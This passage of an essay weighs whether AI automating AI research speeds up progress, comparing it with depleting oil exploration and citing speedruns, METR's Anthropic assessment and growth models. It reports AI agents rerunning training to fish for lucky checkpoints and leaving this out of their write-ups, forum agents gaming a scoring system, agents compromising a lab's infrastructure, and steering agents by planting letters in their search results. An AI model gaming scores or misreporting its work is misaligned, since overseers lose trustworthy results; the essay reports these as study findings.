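All five models slowed down after the first day. Fable 5's gains fell from 280 steps a day to an average of 37, and it took nearly nine times as long to double its first day's gain. The table exaggerates the slowdown a little, because Prime Intellect started several runs for most models and continued only the one that was ahead after about 24 hours. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, far too little to explain Fable 5's slowdown.

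Better models still made much more progress in the same time. Fable 5 made more progress in one day than GPT-5.6 Sol made in six, and in about three days Opus 5 saved 370 steps, while its predecessor saved 272. *From Grind to Grasp* counts progress as recursive self-improvement only if each system helps produce a successor that can make comparable further improvements with less work. Newer models needed less work in the speedrun, but the results don't show how much their predecessors helped to build them.

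In Fable 5's run, total effort doubled about three times between the end of the first day and day 8.7, while training became only 10 percent more efficient, or about a seventh of a doubling. Dividing the efficiency doublings by the effort doublings gives a naive estimate of about 0.05 for the returns parameter, r, far below the threshold of 1.

But this calculation counts effort only from when the agent started, although people had already put much effort into the recipe it began with. If their work was equivalent to 100 days of the agent's, the same period would have raised cumulative effort from 101 to 108.7 agent-days, only about a tenth of a doubling, and r would be about 1.3. A curve that flattens within a week is therefore compatible with either a high or a low r. The contest is also too narrow to represent AI research as a whole, since it involves a single small model and the winning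 changes all affected how that model learns from each batch of data.

Some of the later gains came from ideas that had failed before. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest saved 31 steps. Opus 5 set a record by returning to a setting after other parts of the recipe had changed. An improvement to a training recipe can make a rejected idea work, whereas finding an oil field doesn't put oil into the dry holes nearby. Several of the weaker models discarded ideas after one bad result, so they missed these opportunities.

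None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found the same useful ideas. In a similar test by the company Intology, agents given about 2.7 days recovered less than 10 percent of the progress humans had made in five months.

More thinking between experiments may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by 38 percent and its total cost by 53 percent. The efficiency gain is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero.

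### Many agents, few projects

Running more models at once may add little if they all find the same ideas. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment in which Averroes Labs let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. Their choices were as concentrated as if they had been spread evenly over about 60 projects, while people's choices were much more spread out.

The lab then gave the agents a procedure:

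1. Divide the field into five to ten options, with a few example projects for each.
2. Give each option a weight according to how much promising work it contains, ignoring how crowded it seems.
3. Use a computer's random number generator to pick one option, with the chances set by the weights.
4. Divide that option in the same way, and continue until only one concrete project is left.

With this procedure, the agents were as spread out as if they had chosen among about 890 projects. The random draw produced this spread. Agents that instead picked a favourite from their list of options were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help, presumably because similar models tend to pick the same one.

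A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a large research effort. If 120 agents choose at random among 60 equally popular projects, they will cover about 52. Having 1,200 agents adds only about eight more. With 890 projects to choose from, 120 agents cover about 112 and 1,200 agents cover about 660. The 60-project case corresponds to a very low λ in the growth equation, and the 890-project case to a much higher one. The calculation overstates the waste, because a second agent on the same project may notice something the first one missed.

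Random choice also sometimes sends an agent to a less promising project, and Fantl reports that the lab could not measure the resulting loss. Even so, the experiment suggests that duplication depends partly on how people instruct their agents, so a company may be able to raise λ with little effort. Agents can also coordinate directly. In a study of how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, Anthropic let parallel agents share findings and code through a forum.

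Averroes Labs tried about 50 versions of a letter recommending the procedure, placing them in the search results of about 5,300 independent agents. Agents often ignored the letter when it gave them orders. Changing only the title, from an instruction to a phrase that matched what the agents were searching for, raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used the procedure from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16.

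### What short tests with fixed scores leave out

An agent can raise its score without making real progress. In Epoch AI's test, both models, Fable 5 and Sol, repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Anthropic's forum agents also gamed their scoring system. Limiting how often they could submit answers stopped this only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

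Writing a test's rules with cheating in mind helps prevent it. Jaffe and Sherburn did this and found no cheating in the leading models' official TasteVal solutions. Prime Intellect also did this and found none in its speedrun. An AI company would need similar safeguards for research where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check the agents' work carefully, which reduces the benefit of automating it.

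The experiments were also small. TasteVal allowed one chip for 40 hours, and the longest speedrun lasted less than nine days, while companies train their leading models on vast numbers of chips. In TasteVal the researcher ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip. Researchers who run experiments side by side have fewer chances to learn from one before planning the next, so a company might not be able to do the same research in the same time with half as many chips.

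The most important limit for the comparison with oil is that every model in these tests starts from the same point. This is like testing each new generation of seismic equipment on an identical untouched basin. The tests measure how fast models are getting better at research, but not how fast the remaining improvements are getting harder to find. Outside the tests, a successor model has to look for improvements that people and earlier models missed. TasteVal's three-month doubling time therefore measures only one of the two rates that r depends on.

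Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities AI research needs are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Better test results have not always led to faster progress overall. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that an AI system had improved on the best known solution to each of the five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial computing cost. Yet in August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation, and called this something of a puzzle. Public records omit what AI companies keep private, so the companies' internal data may explain part of the puzzle.

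## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: has automation sped up progress?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all delegated part of their research to AI, and some of their internal data on this became public in autumn 2026. Most of the figures measure inputs, such as the hours AI agents work or the amount of code they write, and only a few measure output, meaning how fast the companies' models improve.

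If an oil company drills twice as many wells and finds the same amount of oil as before, its yield per well has halved. Similarly, if AI doubles a company's research effort and its models keep improving at the same rate, its research productivity has halved. Faster progress doesn't show that productivity hasn't fallen, because effort may have grown even faster.

| Research effort | Pace of progress | Research productivity |
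|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Unchanged | Halves |
| Doubles | Doubles | Unchanged |
| Quadruples | Doubles | Halves |

Companies were adding staff and compute quickly even before AI agents could help much. AI labour speeds up progress only if it adds to that growth, rather than replacing people the companies would otherwise have hired.

### Anthropic: about twice the earlier pace

The best evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, most of the team concluded that Anthropic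 was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best reproduce the results:

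expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

Here *a* measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If *a* is 1, one more unit of ability raises the score to 73 percent. But it also takes about one unit to get from 95 to 98 percent. So when models are close to full marks, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated ability. Scores on many of Anthropic's tests are approaching that range.

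Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include unreleased models. These newer models made a lasting speedup look more likely than a one-time jump.

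The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included other developers' models. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

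### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If compute grew at the same rate in both periods, it added about the same amount to each year's progress, so something else must account for the difference. Suppose compute supplied half of Anthropic's yearly progress before October 2025. If it still supplies that amount while total yearly progress has doubled, everything else now contributes three times as much as before.

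The rest could be due to AI or to other factors, such as hiring. Anthropic took on more researchers, and one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's staff guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. If the 80 percent figure is right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.7.

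The employees' estimates of their own speed are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, their average answer was that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, raised similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, which produced the fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it asked exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it.

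If staff really did 12 times as much work and progress was 1.7 times as fast, each unit of work would contribute about a seventh as much as before. Some of that drop may come from exaggerated answers, and some from researchers waiting for chips. Some would also be expected as any search expands. One researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so some experiments never happened, but with AI's help people now try far more. The experiments they used to skip were presumably less promising, like the prospects that oil companies drill only in a boom.

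METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says that most of the evidence the team found most informative was redacted. The missing material includes details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. The estimates would have been especially useful for judging research productivity, because they separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other labs go faster.

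Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares while METR worked there. A company in that position may want investors to think that it is improving quickly. But its chief executive called for slower AI development during the same weeks, and in August the company gave a lower public estimate than METR's, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators behind that estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

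METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

### OpenAI: four times the workdays

OpenAI has published the most detail on inputs. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that AI agents worked fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median at $2,400 a day, about four times the August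 figure.

OpenAI also estimates that in October the agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The estimate covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and those choices change over time. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

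Agents' success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness limits how much agents can speed up a whole project. Suppose a project is half monitoring and half writing serving code, and an agent's successes take no time while a person has to do everything else. The person would have 48 percent of the original work left, so the project would go about twice as fast. If agents then became perfect at monitoring, 37.5 percent would be left, and the project would go only 2.7 times as fast as it would without agents.

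People also steer much of the work that agents complete. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The agents' clearest success was in fixing technical problems. One team has stopped holding office hours because so few researchers now bring it such problems.

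In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company also had far more compute by then, so the increase can't be due to agents alone. Even with the added compute, chips seem to be scarce. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models that month for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to training them by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, which suggests that researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

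Nobody has measured how much an agent's workday is worth relative to a person's. If the two were worth the same, OpenAI's research labour in August would have been 4.1 times what its people supplied alone, and a steady pace of progress would mean that output per workday had fallen by about three quarters. If an agent's workday were worth a tenth of a person's, research labour would have been 31 percent more than its people supplied alone, and the same steady pace would mean that output per human-equivalent workday had fallen by about a quarter.

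OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully speeding up its research but expects overall progress to rise less than these activity measures do. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, compares the companies on Epoch AI's public index. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate has been roughly constant since. On that evidence, OpenAI has added a lot of AI labour without a second visible speed-up, and its research productivity has probably fallen.

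It may be too early to tell whether automation has sped up progress, however. Agents did not overtake people in hours worked until June, and an improvement shows up in a model's scores only after a training run. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

### Google DeepMind: automation of parts

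Google was the most sceptical of the three companies about whether automation had sped up its own research. In its October safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the research with people still involved.

Google nevertheless uses AI heavily. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the share reached 75 percent in April, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Engineers approve the code, and the figure covers all of Google's products, not just AI research. The share is also a poor measure of how much code Google produced in total. If engineers wrote as much code by hand in April as in the autumn, the total doubled. If the total was unchanged, they wrote half as much by hand, and Google may have saved labour without adding any research.

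In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links self-improvement to faster releases, with four Gemini 4 models already out.

His remark and the October report can both be true, although they seem to conflict. AI can do a large part of the work while the overall pace stays the same, in which case research productivity falls. A company can also launch models more often by releasing smaller improvements. Something may also have changed between October and late November, but a launch schedule is weak evidence of that.

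| Company | Work done by AI | Pace of progress | Best-fitting pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff say they work about 12 times faster | About twice the earlier rate | Faster progress, probably with lower research productivity |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in August | Roughly constant since 2024 on the public index | More effort at a steady pace, so lower research productivity |
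| Google DeepMind | Parts of the research | No significant overall acceleration by October | More automation at a steady pace, with the added effort unknown |

A shortage of chips, duplicated projects or low-quality work by agents could lower research productivity in this table even if good ideas were not running out. Similarly, an oil company would record less oil per rig-hour if it counted the hours its rigs spent waiting for parts.

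### The public index and why the measures disagree

Epoch AI's own index includes models from all developers, and its record score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November that the model had beaten the trend. About a week later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. Two scores above the trend may mean that progress has sped up, or they may be ordinary variation around the old rate.

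The earlier trend itself resulted from an acceleration. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and attributes this to reasoning models.

Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's can show different trends because they contain different tests. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's at the top end. If progress sped up in coding but not in mathematics, an index made mostly of coding tests would bend upwards while one made mostly of mathematics tests stayed straight. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because he thinks coding by agents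 matters more for starting a feedback loop.

Whether progress appears to speed up also depends on which models are included. A record of the whole industry can rise steadily while one company speeds up to overtake another. Anthropic's data also include unreleased models, so a change can appear there before outsiders see it.

### A single step or a strengthening loop

nostalgebraist uses the public index to argue that AI agents may not have caused Anthropic's acceleration at all. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the reason. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company has had one such change, and the industry is not moving at four times its original rate. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

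METR's assessment allows for this, since it gives factors other than AI a large role in late 2025. But METR also attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. Either the pace rose during the year, or it stayed at twice the old rate throughout and the other factors faded as AI's contribution grew. Another pseudonymous writer, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform* and guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. A jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the points well. Because the error bars are wide, dprkay does not rule out noise.

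How long the faster pace lasts is better evidence than its size, because the effect of a single boost to research effort should fade. For example, assume that λ and r both equal 1 in the growth equation, and that research effort and software efficiency each triple every year. If AI suddenly doubles research effort, and effort then resumes tripling each year, the pace of progress doubles at first. A year later it is only 1.2 times the old pace, because the faster progress has used up the easier improvements sooner. To keep the pace doubled, AI would have to add more and more effort throughout the year. A new training method could also sustain the pace for a while if it opened a little-explored area of research, as deepwater drilling opened new oil fields in the Gulf of Mexico.

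In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI systems help to build better ones but expects much of the added effort to be wasted. Anthropic's figures fit this well, since much of the benefit could have been lost between a twelvefold personal speed-up and a twofold gain in progress. OpenAI's and Google's figures also fit.

Others read the same kind of data as the start of an acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Claude Mythos Preview, argues that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months, though its title gives a higher figure. It asks whether a faster trend had begun, and considers whether extra compute could explain the gain. METR later found that the faster pace continued in newer models and was not caused by faster growth in compute, which strengthens the case for a lasting change.

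Lambert could still be right, because a loop can waste most of the effort that AI adds and still double the pace of progress. His prediction about where the loop leads holds if the losses grow so quickly that each new generation of models speeds up research by less than the last. For his opponents to be right, Anthropic's line must keep getting steeper, and one year of data with wide error bars isn't yet enough to show whether it does.

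*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Money may become one. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's graph that AI use by the heaviest users among its researchers doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 per researcher per day at list price. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks the company could afford only a few more doublings.

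## What separates the searches that slowed from those that did not

Research productivity has probably fallen at the leading AI companies, as it did in chip making, drug research and much of oil exploration. But the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, and drug companies brought out about as many new medicines each year as before, while yearly oil and gas discoveries fell by 90 percent. The answers to five questions help explain these different outcomes.

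| Search | Does a find improve the searcher? | Is the stock fixed, or do finds open new ground? | Did the search move to a new kind of resource? | Which other input set the pace? | What fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World oil and gas | Only through profits | Fixed within a basin | Yes, offshore fields | Wells | Yearly finds and finds per well |
| Gulf of Mexico | Only through profits | Fixed within a basin | Yes, deep water | Wells and platforms | Productivity until about 1970, but it later recovered |
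| American shale | Only through profits | Fixed in the rock, but the recoverable part grew | Yes, rock that companies had rejected | Wells and the oil price | Conventional output, while total output rose |
| Computer chips | Partly, through design software | Finds seem to have opened new ground | No | Researchers and money | Progress per researcher only |
| New medicines | Hardly | Unknown | Partly, rare diseases | Clinical trials | Drugs per dollar, until about 2010 |
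| Matrix multiplication | No | Fixed, with nothing below 9/4 | No, but a new method helped | None, since proofs are quick to check | The size of each gain, until 2026 |
| Elliptic curve records | No | Unknown | Not yet | Computing | Finds at the highest rank |
| AI research | Yes | Unknown, but some finds open new ground | Yes, reasoning models | Compute for experiments | Probably progress per unit of effort only |

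Extra effort can hide a fall in productivity for a long time. It kept chips improving exponentially, but in drug research it only kept the number of new medicines steady. In recursive self-improvement, the AI systems themselves have to supply the extra effort.

### Finds that improve the searcher

AI research is the only search in the table in which a discovery directly improves the searcher. Cunningham and colleagues think most technologies arguably have some weaker feedback of this kind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which help engineers design better chips. But none of the other searches multiplied its own searchers, so we can't learn from them whether a strong feedback loop would outpace depletion.

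A discovery in AI research may also make AI systems better at only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues consider that AI systems might become very good at certain kinds of optimisation without improving at every kind of algorithmic research. The feedback loop would then speed up for a while and stall at the work that AI still did badly. They therefore treat acceleration as something that can occur at one time and stop later.

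### How a fixed stock of ideas runs down

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model, every new idea is a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques, and producers use only the best one found so far. The better that technique is, the less likely a new draw is to beat it.

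After 1,000 draws, the next one has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a record, because each draw is equally likely to be the best. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) proves a general version of this result for almost any fixed distribution. We should therefore expect a search, whether for seeds or software, to produce about 2.3 records between the 1,000th draw and the 10,000th, and about 2.3 more by the 100,000th.

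What varies is how much each record adds. This depends on the tail of the distribution, which contains the rare, very good ideas. With an exponential tail, a new record beats the old one by the same average amount, however good the old one was. The expected best of n draws is about

mean × (ln n + 0.58)

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 draws therefore improves the best idea by 31 percent, and the next tenfold rise improves it by about 23.5 percent. With a Pareto tail, very good ideas are much more common. If the tail's exponent is 2, doubling the quality threshold leaves a quarter as many ideas above it, and a new record is on average twice as good as the old one. Every tenfold rise in draws then makes the best idea about 3.2 times as good.

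| Draws | Best idea, exponential tail (mean of 1) | Best idea, Pareto tail with exponent 2 (rough, lowest idea at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 12.1 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1,000 |

Whether returns collapse therefore depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. Drug screening seems to have a thin tail, at least if the benefits of compounds follow a bell curve.

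If we count draws as research effort, the exponential tail gives a returns parameter, r, of about 0.12 over the first tenfold rise in draws and 0.09 over the next, and r keeps falling towards zero. The Pareto tail with exponent 2 gives a steady 0.5. Because that is still below 1, a loop in which AI does all the research would still slow down, even with this thick tail. r would exceed 1 only if the exponent were below 1, meaning that ideas twice as good were more than half as common.

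The estimated r of about 5 for chips would require an exponent of 0.2. A tail that thick is implausible, since the average quality of ideas would be infinite. It seems more likely that each smaller transistor brought the next one within reach, so chip researchers weren't drawing from a fixed stock of ideas. The choice of unit also matters, as it does with chess ratings. Jones points out that if the logarithm of an idea's quality has an exponential tail, the quality itself has a Pareto tail. For the self-improvement loop, the relevant unit is efficiency, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

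Nobody has measured the tail for ideas about AI. Kortum's earlier version of the model, in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), derived the Pareto tail by assuming that productivity grows at a steady rate. He therefore inferred the tail from the growth record. Jones suggests testing the model by looking at the flow of valuable ideas. Steady growth needs only a constant flow if each valuable idea brings a proportional improvement, as with a Pareto tail, but it needs a rising flow if the tail is thinner. Kortum saw little upward trend in American inventors' patents, but Jones finds that patents and academic papers have both risen substantially. That favours thinner tails, though patent counts also depend on law and on companies' habits.

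The tail matters less if discoveries change what researchers look for. *Innovation as a search process*, a set of lecture notes on Kortum's model, compares two cases with a constant number of researchers:

- If the researchers keep drawing from the same distribution, improvements become rarer and growth falls towards zero.
- If every improvement raises the quality of the worst idea they would consider, in proportion, improvements keep coming at the same rate and growth never slows.

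In the growth equation, the second case has no depletion, so β is zero and a feedback loop that multiplied the number of researchers would accelerate. A driller gets a comparable effect from opening a new basin, but not from finding an oil field.

### When ideas can combine with one another

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. If each idea can pair with every other, 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 give 19,900. Doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so discoveries can add new pairs faster than researchers try them.

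Most pairs of ideas are worthless. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most weren't like chicken ice cream. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on Weitzman's model, supposes that 1 percent are useful. The first 100 ideas then produce 49 more, and the resulting 149 produce another 61. Growth looks ordinary at first, but after six rounds there are 153 million untested pairs. If each test costs $1 million, the entire 2020 output of the US economy would pay for only 21 million tests.

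Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, since there will always be more potential ideas than anyone can process. Once we reach that limit, progress depends on the resources available for testing. If a constant share of tests succeeds, doubling the stock of ideas takes twice as many tests. That makes r equal to 1 if we measure progress by the number of ideas. If good combinations become rarer, r is lower.

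AI could make the tests cheaper, but in this example that wouldn't remove the limit for long. At $10,000 a test, the US economy could pay for 2.1 billion tests a year, more than enough to test the 153 million pairs. About 1.5 million of those pairs would be useful, and the next round would have more than a trillion pairs to test.

AI could also choose better tests. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model it as a tool that predicts which combinations of ideas will be valuable, as the company Atomwise does with possible drug molecules. According to the essay, they doubt that even a superintelligent machine could keep up indefinitely. With 266 ideas, combined in groups of any size, there are about as many combinations as atoms in the observable universe. But a searcher doesn't have to examine every combination. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that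 useless combinations never reached an inventor's conscious mind, and a good predictor could discard them similarly.

In mathematics, AI has improved both the supply of ideas and the testing of them, because Lean can check a proof without real-world tests. In drug research, chemists already had far more candidates than they could try in patients, so a larger supply helps little. AI research is somewhere in between. Agents can propose experiments almost without limit, but running them takes chips, so Weitzman's limit is largely the compute bottleneck. Choosing experiments well therefore helps more than proposing more of them. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments efficiently in TasteVal, which is encouraging.

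Jones combines the two models. If the number of combinations grows explosively while good ones become explosively rare, as with most thin tails, the two effects cancel and growth is steady. With a Pareto tail, growth explodes. This assumes that researchers can evaluate every combination, or at least sort through them without using resources. If exploring each one takes real resources, progress slows, according to the essay.

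Some evidence suggests that inventions come from combining existing technologies, but it is incomplete. Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three-quarters in recent decades. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) calls empirical support for the general view that new ideas come from combining old ones limited and often inconclusive. A rising share of combinations also doesn't show that good combinations are plentiful.

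### Moving to new ground

Moving to deep water and shale did more for American oil production than searching the old fields more closely could have. The introduction of reasoning models in 2024 looks like a similar move in AI, since OpenAI's progress on the public index then roughly doubled in speed. It is hard to predict when such moves will happen, partly because the tools they need may come from other industries, as they did in the Gulf of Mexico.

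Competition affects whether firms attempt ambitious research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between combining similar ideas and combining very different ones. Combining very different ideas fails more often but brings larger gains when it works. AI makes it easier, so at first firms become more ambitious. But AI also helps their rivals replace each innovation sooner, which cuts short the profits from it. Under some conditions, once AI does enough of the research, firms return to incremental work. AI companies already overtake one another within weeks, so they may have a strong incentive to return to incremental work too.

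The early evidence on whether AI widens or narrows scientists' searches is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues, who found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by 4.63 percent. They also cite Hill and Stein, who found that the protein-structure system AlphaFold2 drew basic research towards proteins whose structure had been unknown. An AI tool seems more likely to widen a search if it supplies missing information than if it mainly speeds up work on subjects with plenty of data, which gives researchers more reason to stay with those subjects.

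### The input that sets the pace

Drug chemists became hundreds of times more productive at making molecules, but companies still had to test the molecules in patients. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how far AI can speed up a field depends on how severe such bottlenecks are, as well as on the share of research tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

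Davidson, Halperin and colleagues are more optimistic about the speed of growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long bottlenecks last, since one that lasts for decades can prevent an explosion but one that AI removes within a year barely affects the outcome.

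The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may also limit progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the usual assumption that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. It still concludes that automation will probably produce a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence for one, and especially for its date, is incomplete. Oil companies face a similar limit, because a thousand rigs in one small basin would drill many of the same structures before anyone could study the results.

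### How each step of the oil comparison holds up

| Step in the argument | In oil | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers reach the largest finds early | True within a basin, because a large field is a large target | Doubtful, because an important idea can be very hard to find |
| Each large find leaves poorer ground behind | True until companies open new ground | Partly true, but a find can also make a rejected idea work |
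| Better instruments don't add to the stock | True of oil in the ground, but false of oil that people can recover | Unknown, because new ideas can become ingredients for others |
| Finds shrink although instruments improve | True worldwide since the 1960s, with a recovery in parts of the Gulf | Not yet clear, since efficiency still grows at least threefold a year |
| A better searcher finds smaller and smaller things, so progress slows | Often true, but the searcher doesn't multiply | Follows only if r stays below 1, or if another input holds the loop back |

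The comparison with oil exploration works best when many searchers refine one method against one score. A better tool then lets them make the large finds sooner and leaves mostly small ones, as in Arps and Roberts's model of exploration. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly describes AI agents as robots that help people pick apples and clear the low branches. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a linkpost to the same note, agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a month of professional effort. They then stalled until a stronger model or better supporting software arrived, and a second agent added much less than a second person would have.

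On this account, each new generation of models brings a single jump. Suppose one person works full-time on a problem and a new model arrives every four months. If each jump is worth one month of that person's work, the agents add 25 percent to the pace of progress, which is useful but far from explosive. For progress to keep accelerating, the jumps would have to get bigger or come more often. They might well do both, because a stronger model can find ideas that no number of copies of a weaker model would have found. Such a model would be more like the equipment that let companies drill in deep water than like a sharper survey of an old field.

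Oil exploration is a poor guide to what happens when the searcher improves itself, because oil doesn't improve a geologist's judgment. Its history contains no example of a feedback loop that multiplies the searchers fast enough to outpace depletion, so we can't use it to rule one out.

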